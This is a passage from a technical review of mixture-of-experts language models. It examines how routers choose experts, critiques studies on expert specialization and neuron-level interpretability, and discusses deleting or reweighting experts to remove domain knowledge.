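Their first proposition makes this more precise. Take a collection of hidden states and find the r directions that account for most of their size. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying along those directions, and let I leave a vector unchanged. Then

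‖Ph − Ph′‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(h − h′)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h − h′)‖

Double bars around a vector mean its length. ‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector that lies along the main directions. The last term covers the remaining directions and is small when the hidden states differ little along them. Two tokens that are similar along the main directions therefore get similar scores.

In the toy layer from the beginning of this report, the router gave the hidden state (1, 2) the scores 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, and so selected experts 1 and 3. The nearby state (1.1, 2) gets 2.02, 0.65, 0.9 and −0.9, which selects the same experts. But the state (2, 4), which is much further away, gets exactly twice the original scores and also selects experts 1 and 3. Similar hidden states are therefore sufficient for similar routing but not necessary. The paper's abstract calls them both sufficient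 and necessary, although its plots for five models show that very different hidden states can have similar scores.

Closely preserving the router's scores doesn't guarantee the same selection of experts, because a tiny change can swap two experts with nearly equal scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed the less important directions from hidden states in the tenth layer of several models, keeping 1,200 of 2,048. The highest-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

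This account explains why the evidence looks mixed. The router can respond to a token's subject or part of speech only through the hidden state, which represents the token, its syntax and its subject together, in proportions that change from layer to layer. Experiments by Fan, Messmer and Jaggi support the emphasis on hidden states. When they routed whole sequences, a router with frozen weights produced assignments similar to those of a learned one.

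Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick go further and conclude that specialization comes from the hidden states and not from the routing architecture. This conclusion is too strong, because P determines which differences between hidden states affect the selection. Two tokens can differ greatly in a direction that P removes and still go to the same experts. Their second proposition describes one way training produces such a direction.

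### Why balancing hides what tokens share

The second proposition writes the hidden state of token t as hₜ = μ + ξₜ. The vector μ is the part that all tokens in the set share, and ξₜ is what distinguishes token t, with the ξₜ averaging to zero. For T tokens and N experts, the proposition uses a simplified balancing loss:

L(P) = ‖ (1/T) Σₜ softmax(Phₜ) − (1/N) · 1 ‖²

The bold-looking final term is simpler than it appears: 1 stands for a list of N ones, so (1/N) · 1 gives every expert an equal share. The loss is zero when the router's average probabilities are even. If all the scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, the ξₜ cancel in the average, and the loss becomes approximately

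L(P) ≈ (1/N²) · ‖Pμ − c · 1‖²

where c is the average of the entries of Pμ. This is smallest when every entry of Pμ equals c. The shared part of the hidden state then adds the same amount to every expert's score, which changes neither the softmax nor the selection.

For example, suppose the shared part adds 0.3 to expert 1's score and nothing to the others. Expert 1 then has an advantage for every token. Balancing removes this advantage by making the router insensitive to what the tokens have in common, so the router sorts them by their differences.

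The balancing scope determines what tokens have in common. Within a single chemistry article, the subject is part of μ, so balancing pushes the router to ignore it. In a varied global batch, the subject varies between tokens and is part of ξₜ, so the router can use it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest this may explain the Qwen team's finding that narrow scopes suppress domain preferences. They also note that the proof covers a router trained only to balance, so real training should weaken the shared direction rather than remove it.

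Their measurements fit this prediction. In gpt-oss-20b, trained with a load-balancing loss, the hidden states of different tokens became more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs did not, because the router had become less sensitive to the direction the hidden states shared. Trinity-Mini-Base, trained without the loss, showed no such drop in sensitivity. But the two models also used different optimizers, and Trinity's hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. A second pair, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, has the same architecture but again differs in both optimizer and balancing method.

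Router biases could also account for the contrast. A shared direction shifts an expert's score by the same amount for every token, and a bias can roughly cancel that shift without changing the router's weights. A model that balances with biases may therefore not need to suppress the direction.

### One word in two contexts, one question in many solutions

To test whether token identity determines routing, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context, then compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected. Most of the experts were the same in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They found a similar result with a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts. In early layers, the hidden state is still close to the token's starting vector, which is the same in every sentence, and each attention step adds information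 from the context.

The test is a good illustration but covers only one word and one sentence in one model. The result conflicts with OpenMoE's context-independent specialization, which Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute to insufficient training. That explanation is doubtful because the main OpenMoE model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, whereas many of OLMoE's expert selections had settled after about 20 billion. Xue and colleagues used the third layer by default, but this doesn't explain the conflict either, because they reported no significant differences between layers.

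Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick made a larger comparison, using sequences instead of single words. They took 100 sequences of general web text and 100 of mathematical text, and compared the average hidden states and expert use of every pair. Sequences with more similar hidden states tended to use more similar experts. Hidden states were less similar between the two collections than within each one. This would explain why researchers often find different expert use across broad domains.

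The pattern was harder to interpret within one domain. The researchers collected 60 language models' solutions to 30 mathematics competition problems and ran these texts through three mixture-of-experts models. For each text, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections. They then compared the sets using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of experts the sets share by the number that appear in at least one. The sets {1, 3, 5, 7} and {1, 3, 5, 8} share three of five distinct experts, so their similarity is 0.6.

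Routing similarity averaged about 0.6 both for solutions to the same problem by different writers and for solutions to different problems by the same writer. It was much higher for repeated solutions to the same problem by the same writer. A writer's style and method therefore affected routing about as much as the choice of problem. The result does not match experts by number across models, since expert 5 in one model has no relation to expert 5 in another.

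A similarity of 0.6 means that two equally large sets share three quarters of their members. How high that is depends on what fraction of all experts each set contains. If each contained half, random selection would give a similarity of about one third. The texts all concern competition mathematics, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether routing distinguishes mathematics from law. It does show that two texts about the same problem can use different sets of experts.

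Routing can also change between the prompt and the answer. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly identical experts while the model processed them. Expert use diverged as the model generated a long answer to the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the late layers were preparing the opening of the answer, which is similar for many prompts. Removing the standard formatting around the prompt reduced the effect, and a model that does not write out its reasoning showed no comparable effect. Routing at the end of a formatted prompt may therefore reflect the coming answer's format more than the prompt's subject.

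### The standing committee

This problem bears directly on *The Illusion of Specialization* (ACL 2026), in which Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that a small "standing committee" of routed experts dominates processing in every subject. They mainly used questions from MMLU, grouping its 57 subjects into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law.

For each question, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the router's probabilities in every layer, by default at the last token of the prompt. They averaged the probabilities within each domain, took the k experts with the highest averages, and calculated the Jaccard similarity between domains. The similarity is 1 if two domains share all of their top eight experts, and 7/9, or 0.78, if they share seven. Random sets of eight from 64 experts would share one expert on average, for a similarity of roughly 0.07.

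| Model | Experts selected | Average Jaccard | Lowest Jaccard | Gini coefficient | 1 − k/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

An average of 0.87 means that two domains typically share about 93% of their top experts. To find the committee, Wang, Xu and colleagues kept experts that were in the top k for more than 80% of domains. They then chose those for which no other expert had both a better average rank and a more consistent rank. The committees had one to five members and received up to 70% of a layer's routing weight.

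The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 when all experts have equal weight and approaches 1 when a few have nearly all of it. If one fixed set of k experts shared the weight equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N, which the last column gives. The reported values are only slightly higher. Wang, Xu and colleagues interpret Qwen3's high value as a sign that larger pools of experts concentrate routing more strongly, but eight experts are a smaller fraction of 128 than of 64, which would raise the coefficient anyway.

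Such concentration is surprising in models trained to balance their loads, because balanced loads would give a coefficient close to 0 when averaged over varied text. Muennighoff and colleagues found fairly even use of OLMoE's experts on C4 when they counted tokens at every position. The simplest explanation is that the last token of an MMLU prompt is not representative of the text before it.

Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way in every subject, for instance with "Answer:". If the prompts in this test did, the router received the same final token in chemistry and law questions, and the model then had to predict one of the same four letters. A router that chooses experts by token would therefore produce a high Jaccard similarity, even if it sent the chemical and legal terms earlier in the prompt to entirely different experts.

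The study contains two signs that subject still affects routing. First, its procedure admits only domains whose router outputs form a sufficiently distinct cluster. The committee analysis includes all nine domains, so their outputs apparently differed even where the top experts were the same. Second, Wang, Xu and colleagues found that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went to the same committee members in at least three domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon went to many different experts depending on context. This fits a division between common structure and specialized vocabulary better than an absence of specialization.

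The committee's membership also depends on k. In the OLMoE analysis, only 39% of the original members remained when k was 6 instead of 8, and fewer than 30% remained when k was 12 or 16.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also applied the procedure to 1,000 web texts from C4 to check that the result did not depend on multiple-choice questions. They tested only DeepSeek-V2-Lite and used four groups of languages, such as European and Asian, as domains instead of subjects. They again found small committees, with one to four members receiving between 12% and 66% of the routing weight. They did not report Jaccard similarities for these texts.

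Both datasets have small committees, and the published lists of members can be compared for the 14 layers that appear in both analyses. The members are identical in one layer, partly the same in seven and entirely different in six. With committees this small, chance would produce a shared member in only about one of the 14 layers. Some experts therefore seem to receive unusual weight across very different inputs, but most of the committee changes with the data.

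Evidence from other token positions supports this weaker claim. In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined the routing of individual tokens and found that most tokens selected the same expert in some DeepSeek layers, while Mixtral's selections were fairly even. A few experts can therefore be widely used without any effect from the last token, though this does not happen in every model or layer.

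### What the choice of method explains

Findings on whether routing follows the token or its context conflict partly because routing differs between layers. In Mixtral, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, routing depends more on the current token in early layers and more on the context or the next word in later ones. A study of only the first layers will therefore tend to find experts for particular words, while a study of only the last layers may find experts for possible next words. OpenMoE is an exception to this pattern.

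The choice of measure affects how large a preference looks. Suppose arXiv papers make up 5% of the tokens in a sample, and an OLMoE expert receives 20% of those tokens but 12.5% of all tokens. The OLMoE measure compares the expert's two rates. A researcher could instead calculate the share of the expert's tokens that come from arXiv, which is 8%, and compare it with 5%. Both comparisons describe the same preference, 1.6 times the average rate, but the second is easier to overlook in a plot. Broad categories can also hide narrow preferences. For example, an expert that specializes in religious words might receive similar shares of the tokens from books, web pages and encyclopedia articles.

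Studies disagree about how strongly routing follows broad domains, even when these differences are accounted for. In OLMoE, text from arXiv and GitHub clearly goes to some experts more than others, and DeepSeek's engineers found uneven expert loads across Pile domains in their own models. But *RouterInterp* found little alignment with Pile subsets in a recent model, so Mixtral is not the only model whose routing follows domain only weakly.

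Routing varies with the domain of the text much more in some models than in others. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified the experts in six models that held an unusually large share of the neurons important to one domain. On new text, these experts received a larger share of the routing in their own domain than in other domains. The difference was 4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 14 in OLMoE and 26 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

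Those domains differ in language and format as well as subject, since they include Chinese text and code and separate multiple-choice questions from free-form answers. Zhou and colleagues found that format alone changed which neurons were important. This is another reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn only from MMLU prompts.

It is also unclear how much of a domain preference would remain if the words were the same. Zhou and colleagues found that the differences in important neurons between domains largely persisted on tokens that occur in every domain, which suggests that context matters as well as vocabulary. A direct test of routing would compare the experts chosen for common words such as "the" and "of" in chemistry and law texts of the same language and format, at every position and layer.

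## What individual experts and their neurons compute

Routing counts show which tokens reach an expert but not what the expert does with them. Three studies from 2026 examined what experts compute in versions of OLMoE. One describes experts as narrow specialists, another describes them as responding to several unrelated things, and the third finds that a single expert contains neurons for different domains. Since all three studied the same model family, their accounts should be compatible if all are correct.

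A neuron is one entry in a feed-forward network's intermediate vector, and its activation is the value of that entry for a given token. An expert's last matrix has one column for each neuron, and the expert's output is the sum of those columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. In dense models, many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

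### Probing single neurons

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Jeremy Herbst, Stefan Wermter and Jae Hee Lee tested whether individual neurons in experts respond to fewer concepts than those in dense models. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), 20 features of code and 10 surface features of text, such as capital letters.

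Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how well a few neurons reveal a concept. Here k counts neurons, not experts. For each neuron j, the researchers calculated

aⱼ = | average activation on tokens with the concept − average activation on tokens without it |

They kept the k neurons with the largest differences and trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from those neurons alone. They scored the classifier with F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. If one neuron is enough for a high score, that neuron tracks the concept closely, but if it takes dozens, the concept is spread across many neurons.

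With a single neuron, the classifiers often came close to their best possible score in mixture-of-experts models but did much worse in dense ones. Scores were also higher for OLMoE than for OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total parameters and seven times as many active ones. Among mixture-of-experts models, scores were higher in those that activate a smaller fraction of their experts. Mixtral, which activates two of eight, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates eight of 128.

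However, the selection procedure favours mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues trained a classifier on every layer of a dense model, or on every expert in every layer of a mixture-of-experts model, and reported the best result. The best result came from 32 candidates for OLMo-7B and from 1,024 for OLMoE, which has 16 layers with 64 experts each.

Each expert also has fewer test tokens. The researchers collected 5,000 tokens per concept and used a quarter for testing, so a dense layer has 1,250 test tokens. An OLMoE expert has only the ones the router sends it, about 156 on average. Suppose every classifier in both models had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors. Luck alone would then raise the best score to about 82% among the 32 dense layers and about 90% among the 1,024 experts. The paper describes no separate data for choosing the best classifier.

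The same bias could produce part of the trend with sparsity. Mixtral has 256 candidates with about 312 test tokens each, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 candidates with about 78 each.

Routing can also unbalance the data. Each sample starts with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but the tokens that reach a single expert may be mostly of one kind. If 95% of an expert's tokens are punctuation, a classifier that always answers "punctuation" has an F1 of 2 × 0.95 / 1.95 = 0.97 without using any neuron. Choosing the highest-scoring expert tends to select such cases. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already filtered the tokens, but they do not describe rebalancing them.

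A fairer comparison would choose the expert using separate tokens, rebalance the sample and divide each dense layer into a similar number of blocks. The current results show that these models usually contain some expert in which the router and one neuron together isolate a concept, but are weak evidence that a typical expert neuron is cleaner than a dense one. A probe can also show that a neuron carries information, but not that the model uses it.

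### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models. An expert that the router selects may still add almost nothing to the hidden state, so they ranked text by gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the length of the vector that the expert adds. They took two million tokens of the Pile in 32-token snippets and kept the 40 snippets with the highest peaks in this length for each expert. They used a language model to generate a one-sentence label from 20 of these snippets and the words that the expert's output made more likely. To test each label, they used a language model to classify whether it fitted 10 more of the expert's top snippets and 10 snippets from other experts. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8.

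Many labels describe narrow tasks. Expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its label had a perfect score. Expert 59 in the layer before it promotes terms from role-playing games, such as "raid" and "spell". It mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", so someone looking only at routing counts would take it for an expert in function words.

A high score does not guarantee a correct label. Expert 60 in layer 9 was labeled as detecting proper names and places from non-Western cultures, with an F1 of 0.88. On closer inspection, the researchers concluded that the expert detects letter fragments common in those names, such as "iy" and "awa", and promotes similar fragments.

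From such cases, Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks instead of broad domains or single tokens. To test this quantitatively, they divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. This is weak evidence against specialization by subject, because dividing words more finely generally raises the measure by revealing differences that cancel out within a broad cluster. Also, one of the ten broad clusters consists of word stems rather than a subject.

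A further check tested 30 OLMoE experts on 20 new sentences each. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert should, according to its label, process "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word, and it was often the largest contributor. Being the largest contributor is better evidence for the label than being in the top eight, which shows little more than that the router selected the expert, because OLMoE selects eight experts per layer.

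Herbst and colleagues estimated each expert's direct contribution without removing anything, though they call this evidence causal. They did not disable expert 17 to check whether the model would then leave brackets open.

The choice of snippets is a more serious limitation. Both the label and its test rely on the same 40 snippets out of about 62,500, less than 0.1%. A label can correctly describe an expert's strongest outputs but miss most of what the expert does.

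### Several unrelated features in one expert

*RouterInterp*, by Ilya Lasy, Nora Yinuo Cai and Kola Ayonrinde, tests expert labels more broadly. For each expert, the researchers collected 15 windows of text in which it processed at least one token and 85 in which it processed none. A language model then used the expert's label to tell the two groups apart. Labels made with the Herbst procedure had an average F1 of 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. On OLMoE, 19% of these labels scored exactly zero, and a list of the 100 tokens each expert received most often did better on average, with an F1 of 0.34.

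These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Always answering "yes" scores 0.26 on this test but 0.67 on the earlier one, where half the examples were positive. The judge was also stricter, and this test concerns when the router selects an expert, not when the expert's output is large. Still, one would expect such low scores if the labels cover only a small part of what each expert does.

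Lasy and colleagues built their own descriptions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state x as a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero. It computes A(x − b) + c, keeps only the largest few entries as z, and reconstructs the hidden state as

x̂ = Dz + b

Training adjusts the matrices A and D and the vectors b and c to make x̂ as close to x as possible. For OLMoE, z has 32,768 entries, called features, of which 32 are active for each token. Because so few are active at once, a feature often corresponds to something recognizable, such as the names of electronic components.

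This suits the study of routers because a router's scores are linear in the hidden state. If rᵢ is the router's row for expert i and d_f is the column of D for feature f, then

rᵢ · x ≈ Σ_f z_f (rᵢ · d_f) + rᵢ · b

Each active feature therefore raises or lowers the expert's score by a specific amount. The approximation is looser in practice, because Lasy and colleagues read the hidden state before the layer's attention step, while the router receives it afterwards. Even so, a classifier using the features predicted the router's selections in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b with an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for predictions from the current token alone. This gap is further evidence that context matters for routing in that layer.

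For each expert, the researchers took the 20 features that did most to get it selected. A language model described each feature, and a clustering algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. The researchers argue that the number would be 1 if every expert specialized in one coherent domain. Random assignment to 50 equal clusters would give an average of 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6.

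They conclude that an expert specializes in a collection of mostly unrelated, fine-grained features, a pattern they call superposed specialization. One expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises and other injuries, to code and mathematical notation, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components. Descriptions that cover such separate cases scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE in the test above, which is clearly better than single labels but still leaves much of the routing unexplained.

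### Whether a broad domain should fill one cluster

The prediction of a single cluster is too strict for an expert in a broad domain, such as the paper's example of medical text. Medical text includes anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, which could easily fall into separate clusters when there are 50.

Load balancing makes about 6 a fairer baseline than 1. With even loads, each expert in both models processes an eighth of all tokens. If the clusters were equally common in text, an expert devoted to one coherent region would have to cover about six of them, and its 20 features would fall into nearly all six. The observed values are roughly halfway between 6 and 16.6, about what one would get by drawing 20 features at random from 14 or 15 of the 50 clusters. This still supports some mixing of unrelated features, but much less than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

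Lasy and colleagues also assign each feature to at most one expert, which can raise the count. If several experts respond to chemistry, they must divide the chemistry features, and less related features fill the rest of each list. But clusters of unequal size would lower the chance value, putting the observed values closer to random. Shuffling the actual features among experts and counting again would give a better baseline.

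The finding also concerns only routing preference, because the researchers did not examine what the expert does for each feature. They suggest that an expert may group inputs that need similar processing even when their content looks unrelated, but they leave that for future work.

### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is interference between features that share neurons. One expert in their results responds to spices and herbs and also to C preprocessor directives. These rarely matter for the same token, so the same neurons could represent both with little confusion. If the same neurons represented two kinds of injury that often appear together, it would be hard to determine from their activity which was present. Training would therefore favour putting related features in different experts and unrelated ones together.

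This explanation assumes that features share neurons. If they share expert neurons as little as Herbst and colleagues report, there is less interference to avoid, and so less pressure during training to separate related features.

The other explanation is that load balancing over a narrow scope pushes the router to spread each subject over all the experts. Each expert then receives part of every subject, so its features look unrelated.

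OLMoE's global batches contain about four million tokens, enough to cover a variety of subjects. The explanation therefore works only if load was balanced over far fewer tokens than the full batch, as it was in most open-source training code. But even global balancing can cause some mixing of subjects within an expert, since a subject with few tokens can't fill an expert's share.

Comparing two models that differ only in balancing scope would help decide between these explanations. If narrow balancing is the cause, the features in each expert should be more closely related in the model with the wider scope. If interference is the cause, they should be unrelated in both models, and features that often occur together should tend to go to different experts. Lasy and colleagues tested neither prediction.

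### Neurons that matter for a domain

Zhou and colleagues measured the contribution of each neuron to different kinds of text. For neuron j of expert i and a collection of text D, the importance is

I(D) = √( Σₜ [gᵢ(t) · aⱼ(t)]² ) · ‖wⱼ‖

For each token t in D, the neuron adds the vector gᵢ(t) · aⱼ(t) · wⱼ to the layer's output. Here gᵢ(t) is the routing weight, which is zero when the router does not select the expert, aⱼ(t) is the neuron's activation, and wⱼ is the neuron's column in the expert's last matrix, with length ‖wⱼ‖. The neuron's importance is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of these vectors over all tokens in D.

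For example, suppose the router selects the expert for two tokens, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and the neuron's activations are 4 and 5. The products are 2 and 1. If the column has length 3, the neuron's importance is √(4 + 1) × 3 ≈ 6.7.

One study compared the most important neurons for nine groups of text: a free-form and a multiple-choice group for each of chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, and a free-form group for code. For each group, it identified the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer from 64 documents, then repeated this with 64 other documents. Across six models, the two sets for the same group shared 58–74% of their neurons. Sets for different groups shared 15–24%, while random sets would share 6.25%.

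Importance depends on the routing weight, so these differences could just reflect how often each domain's tokens are routed to each expert. To check this, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much the sets would overlap if the neurons within each expert had the same order of importance for every domain, and domains differed only in how many neurons they drew from each expert. The overlap between domains would then be 29–49%, well above the actual 15–24%, so different domains rely on different neurons even within the experts they share.

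Restricting the comparison to token types that occurred in all 18 samples controls for vocabulary. The gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap kept 74–91% of its size, so the models used different neurons for the same token in different contexts. Token identity also mattered, since the restriction doubled the overlap between domains in OLMoE from 24% to 48%. But only 6 to 11 token types, depending on the model, occurred in every sample. Because they had to appear in both Chinese text and code, most were probably punctuation or digits, and they may not be representative of ordinary words.

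Format had a large effect on which neurons were important. Free-form and multiple-choice text in the same category shared only 35% of their important neurons on average, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. Some of the neurons that look medical may therefore be neurons for answering multiple-choice questions.

These sets also change during training. The rankings of OLMoE's neurons at the first and last pre-training checkpoints examined had a correlation of only 0.34, although the sets for different domains were about equally distinct throughout. OLMoE's routing settles early, but the roles of neurons within its experts continue to change.

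### How domain neurons spread over experts

A domain's important neurons are concentrated in some experts. The 10% of experts with the most of these neurons held 42–74% of them. To check whether important neurons are concentrated in different experts for different domains, Zhou and colleagues looked at the 28–40% of each domain's important neurons that were important for no other domain. For each domain, they identified the experts in which these exclusive neurons were overrepresented. The table gives averages for these experts over layers and domains.

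| Model | Share of all experts | Share of the domain's exclusive neurons | Share of selections, own domain | Share of selections, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 83% | 40% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 83% | 36% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 83% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14% | 83% | 31% | 12% |
| OLMoE | 17% | 72% | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 66% | 27% | 23% |

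These experts are far from dedicated to their domain. Even in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the router selects them most often, 60% of the selections on text from their domain go to other experts.

The neurons that the formula ranks highest for a domain are necessary for tasks in that domain. The researchers tested this by setting the weights of each domain's top 10% to zero. Without the neurons for code, every model scored 0.4% or less on two programming tests, on which the original models had scored between 29% and 98%. Removing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points on any test.

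This is evidence that the neurons are important, but not that they are specific to the domain. Zhou and colleagues scored each damaged model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had removed. A model that could no longer write coherent text would also fail every programming test. To show that the code neurons were specific to code, they would have needed to remove them and test the model on medicine and chat as well. Those scores would probably fall too, since most of the neurons in each 6.25% set were also important for at least one other domain.

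The medical results are also hard to interpret. Removing medical neurons from Qwen1.5-MoE raised its score on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, from 15% to 35% or 46%, depending on which neurons the researchers removed. The original model had answered "maybe" to almost every question, and the altered models no longer did.

### Can one expert fit all three accounts?

The main findings could all hold for a single expert, such as expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer, which has 1,024 neurons. Its largest outputs might close LaTeX brackets, so a label based on the snippets that produce them would describe that function. Its smaller outputs might serve several unrelated features, which would appear in a description of all the tokens routed to the expert. Mathematical papers and medical questions might then rely on different neurons within it.

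The stronger conclusions are harder to reconcile. Short labels perform poorly on ordinary text, which is evidence against the view that one narrow task describes a whole expert. Domain neurons are concentrated in particular experts, which fits poorly with the idea that an expert's features are mostly unrelated. Both could be true if experts divide text partly by language and format, which differ between the groups that Zhou and colleagues used, and only weakly by subject. Applying all three methods to the same experts would be a better test. For expert 17, researchers could remove only the neurons that promote closing brackets and check whether its other functions still work.

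Mixed experts make it harder to remove knowledge by deleting whole experts. Based on the averages in the table, deleting the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B with too many of one domain's exclusive neurons would remove 16% of the experts in each layer. About 17% of the domain's exclusive neurons would remain, along with any neurons it shares with other domains in the surviving experts. The deletion would also redirect an average of 14% of the expert selections for every other domain. It would probably leave some of the unwanted knowledge in place and damage unrelated abilities.

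Deleting individual neurons would be more precise, because the developer could keep the rest of each expert. But 60–72% of a domain's important neurons also matter for another of the nine groups, so the developer would still have to either leave those shared neurons in place or harm other domains.

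## What happens when experts are disabled in ordinarily trained models

Several teams have changed or deleted experts in models trained in the usual way, with no plan to remove any later. These experiments test directly what can only be predicted from counts of neurons and routing choices. Deleting the experts a model uses mainly for one domain lowers its scores in that domain more than elsewhere, but the model keeps most of its ability there.

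### Four tests of targeted removal

In the earlier example of separability, a developer deletes a dozen experts to remove a model's knowledge of virology. Four results together would show that this worked:

- **The target falls.** The model does about as well on virology questions as one that never studied the subject. With four answer options, that may be close to the 25% expected from guessing.
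- **Other abilities hold.** Scores stay the same on other subjects, including close neighbours such as cell biology.
- **Random deletions do not do the same.** Deleting twelve other experts that process about as many tokens leaves virology largely intact. Without this control, the drop could be general damage that happens to show up on hard questions.
- **The knowledge does not return.** After a little further training on virology, the model is no better than one that never knew the subject and received the same training. If it recovers much faster, it had kept most of the knowledge in a form it could not use.

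### What a layer does without one of its experts

Excision works the same way in real models as in the toy layer. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), a study of model compression, describes deleting an expert and its router row while leaving k unchanged. This affects only the tokens that would have selected the deleted expert, for which the router selects the next-ranked expert instead.

In the toy layer, deleting expert 1 left experts 2 and 3 with weights of 0.38 and 0.62. Suppose expert 2 has learned the same thing as expert 1 about this token, so it also outputs (1, 0). The layer's output still changes from (0.46, 0.54) to 0.38 × (1, 0) + 0.62 × (−1, 2) = (−0.24, 1.24). This large change is due to the new weights, since the layer still has what expert 1 had learned about the token.

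In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) separate these two effects. Substitution error arises because the promoted expert's output differs from the deleted expert's, and renormalization error arises because the surviving experts get new weights. They expect substitution error to matter more, because new weights change only the size of each surviving expert's output, not its direction. The toy layer is an extreme case because it has only two active experts and the deleted one carried most of the weight. With eight active experts, losing one usually changes the others' weights much less.

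The altered hidden state then passes to later layers, whose routers may select different experts. A small drop in a test score can therefore mean that the deleted expert did little for that text, that its substitute stored the same knowledge, or that later layers compensated. A large drop can mean that the expert stored knowledge no other expert had, or only that its substitute's output disrupted later layers.

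### Turning experts up and down

A milder intervention keeps every expert but changes how strongly the router favours some of them. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. They tested the models on recognizing emotions in television dialogue, MMLU questions and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

The researchers looked for two kinds of expert. A domain expert is one that the router selects often and with little uncertainty on a task. A driver expert is one whose routing score strongly affects the model's predictions when perturbed. They then multiplied these experts' scores by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8 before the softmax. The table gives DeepSeekMoE's accuracy in percent.

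| Task | Original | Domain experts raised | Domain experts lowered | Driver experts raised | Driver experts lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 60.8 | 62.4 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 51.5 |
| MMLU | 47.6 | 48.7 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 84.6 | 86.8 | 81.3 | 86.8 | 75.8 |

In all three models and all three tasks, raising the experts' scores improved accuracy and lowering them reduced it, which is some evidence that the experts influence the answers. But Hu and colleagues did not adjust randomly chosen experts for comparison, or check whether lowering the mathematics experts' scores also reduced accuracy on the other tasks. They also don't state how many questions they used. The result for driver experts is partly circular, because they chose those experts for their large effect on predictions.

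Two details add to the uncertainty. On GSM8K, raising the scores of domain experts and raising those of driver experts gave identical accuracies to four decimal places in every model, while lowering them gave different accuracies for the two groups, which suggests a copying error. Also, multiplying a score by 1.2 raises it only if it is positive, so expert 4's score in the toy layer would fall from −1.0 to −1.2.

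Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, boosted one expert in each of ten models with 3.8 billion to 120 billion parameters. They first estimated which tokens in a mathematics question had the most effect on the model's loss, and called these domain-specific. They then scored each expert by how often it was active on mathematics, multiplied by how much it favoured domain-specific tokens over common ones. Finally, they tripled the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert.

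Accuracy rose in all ten models, by 3% to 45% of its original value. The test used a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, so each model probably answered around 100. With that many questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, but improvement in all ten models is still unlikely to be luck. However, Do and colleagues didn't test boosting a random expert, so the gains can't be attributed to the choice of expert.

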